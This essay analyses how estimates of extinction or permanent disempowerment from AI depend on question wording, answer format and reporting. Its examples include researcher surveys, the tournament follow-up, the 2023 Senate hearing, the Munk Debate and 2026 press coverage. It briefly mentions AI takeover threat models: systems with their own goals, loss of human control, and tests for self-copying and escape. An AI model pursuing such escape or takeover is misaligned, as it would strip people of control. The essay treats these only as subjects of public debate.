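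| Time window | Next 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

These figures do not fit a constant yearly risk. At the rate implied by the first figure, the total risk by 2100 would be less than 1%. Together, the figures imply a yearly risk of 0.01% at first, nearly 0.3% on average from 2031 to 2050, and about half that for the rest of the century.

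For 2050, the models' forecast is 6%, three times the human experts' 2%, although individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. AIRO also asks the models what they would forecast if AI capabilities advanced faster than expected over the next six months. On that assumption, their probability of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take it from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

Harford's figure for 2050 was under 5%, not 6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that the project runs its forecasts every week, so the two figures probably come from different weeks. Anyone who quotes an AIRO forecast therefore needs to give its date as well as its deadline.

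AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions among those for which nobody yet knows how far this success extends. This is a reason to trust the 0.47% more than the factor of 1.42. The forecast for 2100 is also uncertain because nobody can check it for decades.

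The institute's own announcement contrasts the experts' estimates of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 with one by Dario Amodei, which it describes as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. According to Scribner, Amodei's estimate was for a "catastrophic outcome", which need not mean extinction. The experts' figures are for the death of more than a tenth of humanity. Part of the apparent gap may therefore come from comparing different events over different periods.

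### "Largely unimpeded"

On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a talk at Harvard about the book and then discussed it with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. Kestin and Soares (2026) report the results of an audience survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The survey asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", but set no deadline. Respondents were to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention".

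Among the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could match, the median was 50% before the event and 70% afterwards. The median exaggerates the shift because people chose from seven ranges, and it moved from the middle of one range (40–60%) to the middle of the next (60–80%). The mean rose by only about six points, and 54 of the 89 chose the same range both times.

The respondents had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the matched results cover only about half of the audience of 180. Before the talk, 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 poll of American voters. Their answers don't represent opinion at Harvard, let alone among the public. Some may also have felt pressure to give a higher answer after hearing the speaker, although the survey was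 anonymous.

In 2023, AI researchers who answered almost the same question without the "unimpeded" clause gave a median estimate of 5%. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the clause may have raised their audience's estimates. For example, a person might put the risk at 50% if companies proceed unimpeded and 10% if governments intervene, and think there is a 60% chance of intervention. That person would answer 50% to the Harvard question and 26% to the researchers' question.

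Nobody asked the same people both versions of the question, so the size of the clause's effect is unknown, but it has a limit. An overall probability can't be lower than the "unimpeded" probability multiplied by the chance that companies proceed unimpeded. Someone who answered 50% with the clause and 5% without it would have to put that chance at 10% or less. Probably few people in early 2026 were that sure governments would step in, so the difference between the two groups probably explains much of the gap.

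## How the survey question changes the number

Asking people for a number avoids vague words like "likely", and a careful question can also specify the outcome, the deadline and the assumptions. The answer still depends on elicitation, the way a survey or interviewer asks for the probability. In one study, the median estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million when a different elicitation method was used.

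### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

The study followed up the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics took part. They estimated the probability of various disasters and tried to persuade one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did little to change either group's views. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

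The institute also asked 912 college graduates similar questions. Their median estimate was 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

The researchers then asked the graduates again, this time showing them ten probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. The graduates had to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". Their median answer was 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause.

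The same group of people gave both estimates for AI, but the

 second was 1 in 30 million, lower than the first estimate of 2% (1 in 50) by a factor of 600,000. Expected deaths fell from 160 million to about 270.

### The format and the examples

The second version of the question changed the format of the answer and also added examples, so either could have caused the fall. To separate them, researchers would need to fill in the two empty cells of this table:

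| | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as a percentage | 2% | Not tested |
| Answer as "1 in X" | Not tested | 1 in 30 million |

If people still gave tiny probabilities in the "1 in X" format without seeing examples, the format would be responsible. If people gave tiny percentages after reading that the chance of being killed by lightning is about 0.0003%, the examples would be responsible. Each version of the question would also need its own group of people, because the graduates had already answered once, and some may have taken the second question as a hint that their first answer was too high.

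There is some evidence that the examples mattered. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that when the researchers removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest one left. Karger thought they might be bad at judging small probabilities, or might only be trying to say that the risk was very low.

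If respondents only meant that the risk was tiny, they were translating a phrase like "very unlikely" into a number, and they could see from the list what a very low number looks like. The 2% could be a translation too, since people who answer in whole percentages and think the risk is tiny can choose 2%, 1% or 0%, but not 1 in 30 million.

The format may also have contributed. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that people generally see a "5% chance" as less risky than "1 in 20". Someone who wants to express very little concern might therefore give a lower probability when answering as "1 in X" than when answering as a percentage. But that evidence is about how people read probabilities, not how they produce them, and the effect would have to be extraordinarily strong to explain a 600,000-fold difference on its own.

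The same paper suggests frequencies, such as 1 in 1,000, for probabilities below 1%, where percentages need decimals. However, it advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X, which the list of examples encouraged the graduates to do. One of its remedies is to state a probability in more than one format.

None of this shows which of the graduates' answers was better. The question may have influenced the lower answer as much as the higher one. Researchers can test elicitation methods on risks with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or bee stings, but a method that gives accurate answers about those risks may not do so for extinction. Karger described early results from such tests in which some methods gave more accurate answers than others.

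Rethink Priorities (2024) describes an earlier survey in which Americans gave a median of about 15% for extinction from AI by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1%. The median is more than seven times the graduates' 2%, but the two surveys questioned different kinds of people, so the wording may explain only part of the gap.

### Whether experts would change their answers

In September 2024 Karger said that the institute had not yet tried the second version on experts or superforecasters. No such test seems to have appeared since.

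The effect would probably be smaller for the experts and superforecasters. An institute employee who commented on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that most of the experts already had views on the subject and that superforecasters are more fluent in probability than the public. But even if the AI experts' median fell by a factor of 600 instead of 600,000, it would drop from 3% to 1 in 20,000.

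Experts' forecasts of when AI will reach certain abilities depend on the wording of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. One question was about when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some researchers gave the number of years until this would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Others gave the probability that it would happen within fixed periods, such as the next 10 or 20 years.

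A survey can ask researchers how many years it will take for an event to reach a given probability, or how probable the event is within a given number of years. Both questions ask for the same information, since someone who thinks there is a 50% chance within 20 years can say so in answer to either. Yet the combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years among researchers who supplied the years, and after 34 years among those who supplied the probabilities. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the format also affected the answers to every prediction question in an earlier survey.

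The 2023 forecasts also gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at all tasks by 2047, but the same chance of outperforming them in all occupations only by 2116. This is surprising because an occupation consists of tasks. However, only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about occupations followed questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon.

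Grace and colleagues treat these differences as evidence that the forecasts may not be accurate, and say that a format effect like the tournament's might apply to their own respondents. They also found that researchers who had thought more about AI's social impact gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. If practice at thinking about unlikely disasters led people to much lower numbers, one would expect the opposite. But those researchers may have thought more about the subject because they were already worried.

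### Three questions about extinction

The 2023 survey had three versions of its question about extinction, and no researcher saw more than one of them. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or the deadline. An earlier version of the paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), gives the results:

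| Cause and deadline in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The 10% is odd because the first question covers everything in the second, plus other cases, such as terrorists using AI that works as they intend. The answer to the second should therefore be no higher than the answer to the first, but its median was twice as high.

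The doubling of the median makes the difference between the groups look larger than it was. Researchers tended to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in answers can make the median jump, as it did in the Harvard survey. In the "future AI advances" group, 47% answered 10% or more, compared with 51% in the "inability to control" group, which was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

Chance is still an unlikely explanation. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, more than twice the difference that random assignment alone would typically produce. The 2022 survey also found medians of 5% and 10% for the same two questions, though with only 149 and 162 respondents.

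One possible reason is that the narrower question describes a more detailed scenario. People often judge a detailed scenario to be more probable than a general one that includes it, because the details make it easier to imagine. Another is that some researchers read the question as conditional and estimate how likely humans are to die out or lose power for good if they can't control advanced AI. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 20%, and the chance of disaster in that case at 50%, would then answer 50% instead of 10%.

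Different people answered each question, so the results can't show whether any individual contradicted themselves or how many people would have given a higher answer to the narrower question. Asking everyone both questions would settle that, but people might then notice the problem and adjust their answers, which would hide the effect of the wording.

Adding the 100-year deadline left the median at 5% and reduced the mean by less than two points. Most researchers who worry about AI may expect any disaster to come within a century, or respondents may have paid little attention to the deadline. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right.

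Nearly all of these researchers also answered a fourth question, in which they had to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task. They divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst category was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%.

If anything, the assumption should have raised the answers, and "extremely bad" is at least as broad as extinction and severe disempowerment. The most likely reason for the lower mean is that the researchers also had to assign probabilities to four other outcomes. Someone who gives a disaster 30% when asked about it alone may lower that number after seeing that it leaves only 70% for everything else. Journalists can truthfully report that 38%, 41%, 47% or 51% of the researchers gave a disaster on this scale at least a 10% chance,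 depending on which of the four questions they choose.

### "Extinction or disempowerment"

A question that combines extinction with disempowerment covers most of what people who worry about AI want to prevent, and respondents can answer it without deciding exactly what happens to humanity after AI takes over. But nobody can work out the probability of extinction from the answer.

Anna and Ben, who both put extinction at 3% and permanent AI control at 22%, would answer 25% to the combined question. Someone who put extinction at 25% and permanent AI control at 0% would give the same answer. A headline about a "25% risk of extinction" would match that person's estimate but would be more than eight times Anna and Ben's.

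A survey from February 2026 shows the same problem. Before the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

Some respondents' comments show that they were estimating different things. One put extinction itself below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was a much bigger part of the risk. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if today's kind of humans no longer existed. A third wondered how much control most people have over their own lives now. The median for extinction alone could be anywhere from close to zero to 25%.

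The question did not mention AI either. One respondent who thought complete extinction would be hard to cause was mainly concerned about the further effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Most attendees were probably thinking mainly of AI, but "AI safety leaders see a 25% chance of extinction from AI" would still misstate both the outcome and the cause.

The attendees were also probably not typical of people who study AI. People who think the danger is negligible rarely work on preventing it, and the organisers chose whom to invite. Their 25% is five times the AI researchers' median of 5% from 2023, but the two surveys differed in respondents, year, deadline and the causes they covered, so the gap alone isn't a measure of how much more worried the safety leaders were.

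As with "doom", separate probabilities for extinction and disempowerment would be more informative, and anyone who wanted the combined figure could still add up each person's answers.

### How a median became a share of experts

Reporting can change the meaning of even a precise survey result. In one news headline, the AI researchers' median probability of 5% for extinction became a claim that 5% of experts expect it.

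The original 5% is the median researcher's estimate of the outcome's probability, while the headline's 5% is the share of researchers who expect it. Suppose 100 researchers each give extinction a 5% probability. The median is 5%, but none of them expects extinction. If instead five researchers are certain that AI will kill everyone and the other 95 are certain that it won't, 5% expect extinction but the median is 0%.

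The headline also dropped disempowerment, so readers would think the researchers had answered a question about extinction alone. And someone who gives an event a 5% chance doesn't "expect" it in the usual sense of thinking it will probably happen.

This misreport makes worry about AI look like the view of a small minority, when at least half of the researchers gave the combined outcome a probability of 5% or more, and 47% gave it 10% or more in response to the most general question. A reader could also make the opposite mistake and conclude that half of AI researchers expect a catastrophe.

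The share of researchers who expect a catastrophe is probably small. On the question with five categories, only about one in ten gave the "extremely bad" category a probability of 25% or more, so no more than that could have thought it more likely than not. The true share might be close to 5%, but only by coincidence, because the survey's 5% is a typical researcher's estimate of the chance. An accurate headline would be "Typical AI researcher sees 5% chance of human extinction or permanent loss of power".

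### Whether the numbers mean anything

If a change of format can move an estimate by a factor of 600,000, perhaps nobody should use such estimates. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from orbits and the laws of physics. Extinction from AI has no past cases and no comparable theory, so estimates of it rest on personal judgement. In August 2026 Geoffrey Hinton also spoke of gut feeling in connection with such estimates.

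A good forecasting record doesn't solve this problem. If one person gives an event a 1% probability, another gives it 0.01%, and it doesn't happen, the result provides almost no evidence about who was right. The tournament's shorter-term questions haven't shown whose extinction estimates are better either. The AI experts' median for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', but superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 shorter-term questions that had an answer by mid-2025.

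The medians also don't show how widely forecasters disagreed. Among the superforecasters who gave extinction from AI by 2100 a probability above zero, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. A government that wanted to rely on "what superforecasters think" would have to justify using the median.

Karger replies that people who make decisions about AI already rely on forecasts, whether or not they state them. A politician who calls for new laws against extinction risk is assuming that the risk is large enough to matter, just as one who calls it "remote" and does nothing is assuming that it isn't. People who replace the number with a word are still guessing, but their guess is harder to notice or challenge.

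Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. When a podcast host asked her for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, she said she was an optimist. Asked whether that meant zero, she said no, maybe 15%. Listeners who had heard only "optimist" would probably have imagined a much lower figure. The 15% may have been a poor estimate, but it showed that her optimism was compatible with a risk many people would find terrifying.

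There is also evidence that precise forecasts are more accurate than vague ones on questions people can check. This doesn't mean a precise forecast of extinction is accurate, and Karger accepts that the tournament's figures may be too high or too low.

The objection and the reply are partly about different uses of a number. Khan's 15% was useful because it showed what Khan thought, which "optimist" did not. Multiplying it by eight billion lives to decide how much to spend on safety would require it to be roughly correct, and nothing in the surveys supports that. Because of the tournament's follow-up, anyone who quotes a probability of extinction should also quote the question it answered. The follow-up doesn't show that words would work better than numbers, since the people who gave both 2% and 1 in 30 million might have said "very unlikely" each time.

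Governments can also choose measures whose value doesn't depend heavily on the number. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. Karger suggests that people whose estimates differ by a factor of ten might still agree on sensible rules, such as making AI companies liable for harm. Agreement is harder to reach on costly measures, such as halting AI development, because their value depends much more on the size of the risk.

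## Public debates in which the words were misread

In a Senate hearing or a public debate, the only evidence of how people understood a phrase is what they say next, whereas researchers running an experiment can ask them directly. A speaker may answer a different question from the one asked, or change a claim's meaning when repeating it. The three cases here were chosen because somebody misread a word, so they can show how misreadings happen but not how often.

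### A threat to "continued existence"

On 16 May 2023 a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on how to regulate AI. The witnesses were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, who oversaw privacy and AI ethics at IBM; and Gary Marcus, a retired psychology professor and well-known critic of current AI.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, read out Altman's statement that the development of superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then told Altman, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs", according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Blumenthal called that effect his own biggest long-term nightmare, and asked what Altman's was and whether he shared the concern.

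Altman said he expected "significant impact on jobs", though its form was hard to predict. He described GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature" that would do away with some jobs and create better ones, and said he was very optimistic about the jobs of the future. He did not say whether Blumenthal had understood the quotation.

Montgomery and Marcus also talked about jobs, but Marcus ended by saying he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear. "He never told us what his worst fear actually is", Marcus said, and suggested that the senators find out. Blumenthal let Altman respond. Altman said his worst fears were that the AI industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

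Blumenthal misread the outcome in Altman's claim. A threat to humanity's continued existence could leave no humans, whereas humanity would survive mass unemployment. Blumenthal had already called the loss of jobs "perhaps the biggest nightmare" in his opening statement, so he may have read his own worst fear into Altman's words. But he said only that Altman "may" have meant jobs, which gave Altman an easy opportunity to correct him.

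Altman almost certainly meant something worse than unemployment. Within weeks of the hearing, he signed a statement that AI could cause extinction, as the physicist Max Tegmark mentioned in an interview with The Hub (2023). The transcript can't show why Altman didn't say so then. He may have wanted to avoid the subject, or he may have answered only the last part of a long question.

The cause under discussion also changed, from superhuman AI in the quotation to GPT-4 in much of Altman's answer. People could have full control over GPT-4 and still lose control of a far more capable system. Marcus did separate the two, saying that artificial general intelligence might be 50 years away and would have profound effects on work when it came.

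"Probably" is also easy to misread here. It describes Altman's confidence that superhuman AI is the greatest threat, not the chance that AI will end humanity. AI would be the greatest threat even with a 1% chance of causing extinction, as long as every other danger had a smaller chance. Nobody asked Altman how likely extinction was or by when it might happen.

The claim had become much milder by the time Senator Richard Durbin summed up the witnesses' testimony to the committee. According to Durbin, Altman had said that "things can go quite wrong". That was a fair report of Altman's second answer, but the phrase could also describe an ordinary mishap.

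Extinction did come up later in the hearing. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might, intentionally or not, use AI to kill everyone, and to say what they would do about it. Altman proposed a licensing agency, independent audits, and tests of whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and escaping. He was thus willing to discuss extinction when a senator raised it explicitly.

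The witnesses did disagree about jobs. Altman expected new technology to create better work, as it had before. Marcus replied that the past was no guarantee of the future, and he expected AI to eventually replace a large share of human jobs. Altman's answers to Blumenthal made no claim about extinction that the senators could agree or disagree with.

### The vote at the Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, four AI researchers debated in Toronto whether "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argued that it does. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued that it doesn't.

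| | For the motion | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 67% | 33% |
| After the debate | 64% | 36% |

Munk Debates declared LeCun and Mitchell the winners of its *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) because of a three-point swing in the vote. But the swing is weak evidence that they persuaded anyone. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers asked people to vote by email. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) points out that nobody outside the organisation knows how many did. If supporters of the motion were slightly less likely to reply, the result could have moved three points without anyone changing sides.

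Even the swing in the audience's vote could be misread. A notice from Munk Debates (2023) said that "only 3 percent" of the audience changed their opinions, but three points is the net change, after opposite changes cancel out. If 20% of the audience had moved from for to against and 17% had moved the other way, support would still have fallen from 67% to 64%, but 37% of the audience would have changed their opinions. Before the debate, 92% had said they were open to changing their minds.

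A bigger difficulty is knowing what the 64% had agreed to. The motion didn't say how likely a danger has to be before it counts as a threat, or by when it might come. Consider a voter, Priya, who gives AI a 2% chance of killing everyone this century and a 6% chance of taking permanent control while people survive, and who thinks neither can happen before 2050. Her vote depends on how she reads the motion:

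| How Priya reads "poses an existential threat" | Her vote |
|---|---|
| There is some chance, however small, that AI will kill everyone | For |
| There is at least a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone this century | Against |
| There is at least a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone or take permanent control this century | For |
| AI could kill everyone within 20 years of the debate | Against |

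### "Existential" on the Munk stage

The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, used a broad definition of existential risk when he interviewed the debaters for The Hub before the event. He told Mitchell that it generally meant either the end of human civilisation or damage so bad that civilisation could never get back on course. In her reply, Mitchell described it as "something that's going to essentially kill off all of humanity", which covers only extinction.

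Tegmark's use of "wiped out" broadened as he spoke. He told Griffiths that there were three ways in which people "could get wiped out by AI". The first was an AI system pursuing a goal that conflicts with human goals, and the second was a person using AI to kill as many people as possible. In the third, companies, armies and governments hand over their decisions to AI because those that refuse can't compete. That would disempower people without necessarily killing anyone. Tegmark linked it to extinction by calling loss of control "the first step for a species to go extinct". This is a further prediction, and a listener could accept that people might lose control to AI while doubting that extinction would follow.

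According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording, Griffiths introduced Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential, only after the opening statements and rebuttals. The audience had already voted once by then. LeCun appears as "John" in places, so the summary is a better guide to the order of events than to anyone's exact words.

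The debaters apparently went on to discuss how large a disaster had to be to count as existential. According to Video Highlight, one point was that killing 1% of humanity would be catastrophic but might not be existential. Another was that a system powerful enough to kill 1% might be able to kill everyone. The first point is about the meaning of "existential" and the second is about what such a system could do, so defining the word could help only with the first.

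Agreeing on a definition of "existential" would probably not have changed Mitchell's mind, because she rejected the wider danger as well as the narrower one. When Griffiths asked her about a gradual loss of human agency, in which machines end up making all the decisions, she said she didn't believe it would happen, because people are such a big part of what AI is.

The two sides also differed over which causes to count. Tegmark included malicious people who use AI as a weapon. Mitchell told Griffiths that this was the only plausible route to disaster, but she doubted that AI would give such people new power to destroy humanity. One argument against the motion in the debate, according to Video Highlight, was that harmful use by people doesn't make AI research itself an existential threat. A voter could have accepted Tegmark's view of what a terrorist might do with AI while agreeing with Mitchell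 that the threat came from the terrorist.

### What counts as a "threat"

The word "threat" probably caused more confusion than "existential". Video Highlight describes a final appeal for humility in which the speaker told the audience that they didn't have to be certain of disaster to vote for the motion, because even a small chance of it made AI an existential threat. The other side took the motion to be about whether the danger was substantial. They called the risk negligible and saw no demonstrable danger that would require a pause in AI development.

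LeCun compared the risk from AI with that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million, according to von Wendt. If any chance above zero counts as a threat, this comparison supports the motion LeCun was arguing against. But if a threat has to be large enough to justify a pause, someone who gave extinction a 1% chance could reasonably have voted with LeCun, despite thinking the risk a million times as high as he did.

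Both meanings are correct. People call a volcano a threat to a nearby town even if it hasn't erupted for centuries, but few would say that meteorites are a threat to pedestrians. Audience members had no way to know which meaning the others were using, and the organisers' percentages combine answers based on both.

A number from the debate was also misreported. Von Wendt's original table listed Bengio as giving a 10% to 50% probability of existential catastrophe. A commenter, evidently Bengio, replied that the range was the probability that superhuman AI would arrive. It came from a show of hands at a workshop of researchers, most of whom knew little or nothing about AI safety. Someone who thought superhuman AI had a 50% chance of arriving, and a 10% chance of causing disaster if it did, would put the risk of disaster from it at 5%. Readers of the original table might have thought that person's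 estimate was 50%.

### Five ways of talking past each other

A supporter of the motion later published a list of five ways the two sides had misunderstood each other. The supporter had a stake in the argument, but the debaters' own words confirm most of the confusions on the list.

LeCun told The Hub that making AI safe was "just another engineering problem", like making jet engines reliable, and that if people couldn't build human-level AI safely, they wouldn't build it. He therefore saw no existential threat. Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to recognise the threat so that they would do the work of making AI safe. The supporter compared this to fires, which rarely spread through a modern city, and said an outsider can conclude that they are not much of a problem but the head of the fire brigade should not.

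This is a disagreement about an unstated assumption. Suppose both sides put the probability of disaster at 20% if nobody works on safety and 1% if people work hard at it. LeCun could then say "1%" and Tegmark "20%" without contradicting each other. The supporter thought this confusion played only a small part in the debate, and the two men also disagreed about whether the work would succeed. LeCun told Griffiths he wasn't worried because he had a potential solution, though he acknowledged that nobody had built it yet and that he didn't know whether it worked.

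Second, all four debaters drifted from arguing about whether AI is an existential threat to arguing about when it might become one and whether language models like GPT-4 would lead to that. By the supporter's account, Bengio and Tegmark thought superhuman AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years, partly because of what language models could already do. LeCun thought human-level AI might arrive just as soon, but through other methods. Mitchell thought nothing so dangerous would come in the foreseeable future, but didn't say how many years she meant.

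The motion set no time limit, so a distant danger could still count. The supporter remarked that nobody would object to calling a giant meteor an existential threat if astronomers found that it was due to hit Earth in 2123. Bengio told Griffiths that he would be worried even if superhuman AI were 20 years away, because preparations take so long. Mitchell said that she couldn't possibly predict what AI would be like in 500 years. A listener who took "poses" to mean "poses within a few decades" could accept her view of the near future and vote against the motion. A listener who assumed no time limit would also need a reason to rule out a threat in later centuries before voting against it.

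The third item on the list was mood. Both sides made real arguments, but in ways that also encouraged the audience to feel generally good or bad about AI. The effect is hard to measure, and the supporter admitted that appealing to mood is probably a sensible way to win a debate.

Fourth, the debaters moved between what is true and what governments should do. People often hear "this is a serious problem" as "the government should ban it", so someone who opposes a ban may feel obliged to deny the problem. But a person can believe a problem is serious without supporting a ban. The supporter considered AI a very serious existential risk but mildly opposed a proposed ban on training large models.

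The last confusion was about priorities. Mitchell argued that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as misinformation and bias. The supporter replied that this assumes the motion is false. A more than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within 50 years would deserve attention even if that took some away from other problems, while a vanishingly small chance would deserve none. A commenter objected that attention is limited and that people are right to demand sensible priorities. Limited attention is a good reason to ask which problem matters most, but the answer depends on how likely extinction is, which is what the debate was supposed to be about.

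Clearing up all five confusions would have left at least two large disagreements. LeCun believed he knew roughly how to build human-level AI that stays obedient, while the supporter thought LeCun's design would produce AI with its own goals and no concern for people. Mitchell and her opponents disagreed about how soon anyone could build such systems.

LeCun and Mitchell's side was also divided. *Munk Debate on AI* quotes Mitchell's warning against "unfounded speculations of emerging superintelligent AI" and observes that LeCun doesn't seem to have shared her view. LeCun thought very capable AI was coming and would be safe, while Mitchell thought it was too far off to worry about. Their 36% may include people who found one of these positions convincing and the other absurd.

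### September 2026: one post, several claims

On 8 September 2026 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote on X, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger added a personal estimate of more than 10% "within the next decade".

Hubinger's post was more specific than most warnings. It gave an outcome, a probability and a time window, but not how AI would kill people, what Hubinger was assuming about governments or companies, or how good the evidence was. The post used "we" only for the belief that AI "could" kill everyone, which sets no minimum probability. The estimate of more than 10% was Hubinger's own, so reports that Anthropic's researchers put the risk above 10% attribute one person's number to a group.

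Within eight days, readers could find at least four versions:

| Source | Outcome | Probability | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | AI kills all humans | More than 10% | September 2036 |
| Scribner | AI kills off humanity | "Non-zero" | September 2036 |
| Headline from CBS News | AI kills all humans | More than 10% | None |
| Shendruk | AI destroys us | More than 10% | 2030 |

The second version appeared in Axios the day after the post. Scribner wrote that AI researchers had "publicly acknowledged" a non-zero chance of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. This is true, but it leaves out the size of the risk, which was the most alarming part of Hubinger's claim. Scribner may have worded it this way to cover several researchers, including Jacob Coxon, who gave no figure.

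"Acknowledged" is stronger than anything in the post. People acknowledge facts, such as a debt or a mistake, but Hubinger had described a belief. The sentence understates the probability Hubinger gave and overstates how settled the matter is. It will have left some readers more worried than the original would have, and others less.

In the newsletter Not-Ship, Shendruk changed the deadline to 2030 a few sentences after quoting the post accurately, so a careful reader could have caught the change. But Shendruk used the second version to explain p(doom), so readers may have remembered that one.

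### Different outcomes in one list

Both articles also presented Hubinger's warning alongside other people's numbers. Scribner warned readers that people mean different things by "doom" but listed several people's figures without saying what each person meant by it, so readers couldn't apply that warning to the figures.

The same article included a chart of experts' estimates of how likely various kinds of "catastrophic harm" from AI were between 2025 and 2030. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for dangerous AI capabilities, and the lowest was 12.8%, for false information. A harm can be catastrophic without coming near extinction, and false information is unlikely to kill every human being. But the article's headline was about how AI could kill us all, so these figures look like estimates of the same disaster Hubinger described, only more probable and sooner.

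Shendruk's table lists Dario Amodei's 10% to 25% as an estimate of the chance of extinction, but Scribner reports the same range for a "catastrophic outcome". A reader of both articles could reasonably conclude that Amodei had made two predictions, or that catastrophe and extinction are the same thing.

Sam Altman's entry in Shendruk's table is ">0%", which means only that he doesn't rule extinction out. The figure is a lower limit, so someone who thought extinction was 96% likely could truthfully give either Altman's answer or Eliezer Yudkowsky's, which is ">95%". Altman's figure looks like the lowest in the table, far below Yudkowsky's, only if readers take "more than zero" to mean "not much more than zero".

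LeCun gave Scribner's list a comparison instead of a percentage, saying that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This ranks two dangers but doesn't give the probability of either. A reader who thinks nuclear war has a 10% chance of destroying civilisation might take "a lot less likely" to mean 1%. The same words would also be true if LeCun still thought, as he did in 2023, that the risk was like that of an asteroid.

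Shendruk's main complaint is that p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign", so correcting the deadline and the lists would not have satisfied her. She argues that the authority of such figures comes from the person who gives them, and that people in the industry benefit when the public worries about extinction instead of present harms. She points to more than 1,600 incidents in a public database, including a self-driving car that hit a child and a fraud that used fake videos of the Canadian prime minister.

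Hubinger might not dispute the first point, since the post presented the figure as a personal opinion, but they would still disagree about whether a well-informed person's opinion is a reason to worry. Present harms are a reason to spend money and attention on them, but, as with Mitchell's argument in Toronto, they don't show that the risk of extinction is small.

### "Similarly bad outcomes"

The AI researcher Samuel Marks also referred that week to "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". The blogger Sebastian Benthall found this grimly funny and asked which outcomes are similarly bad to human extinction.

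Marks's phrase doesn't specify how an outcome must be similar to extinction, and which outcomes qualify depends on what makes extinction bad. If extinction is bad because of the number of deaths, a disaster that killed 95% of people would be similarly bad, and a bloodless takeover by AI would not. If it is bad because humanity loses its long-term future, a comfortable life confined to Earth could qualify, as it does under some definitions of existential catastrophe. If it is bad because of the suffering, some outcomes in which everyone survives could be much worse. The 2023 survey of AI researchers was a little clearer, because it asked about disempowerment that was "similarly permanent and severe".

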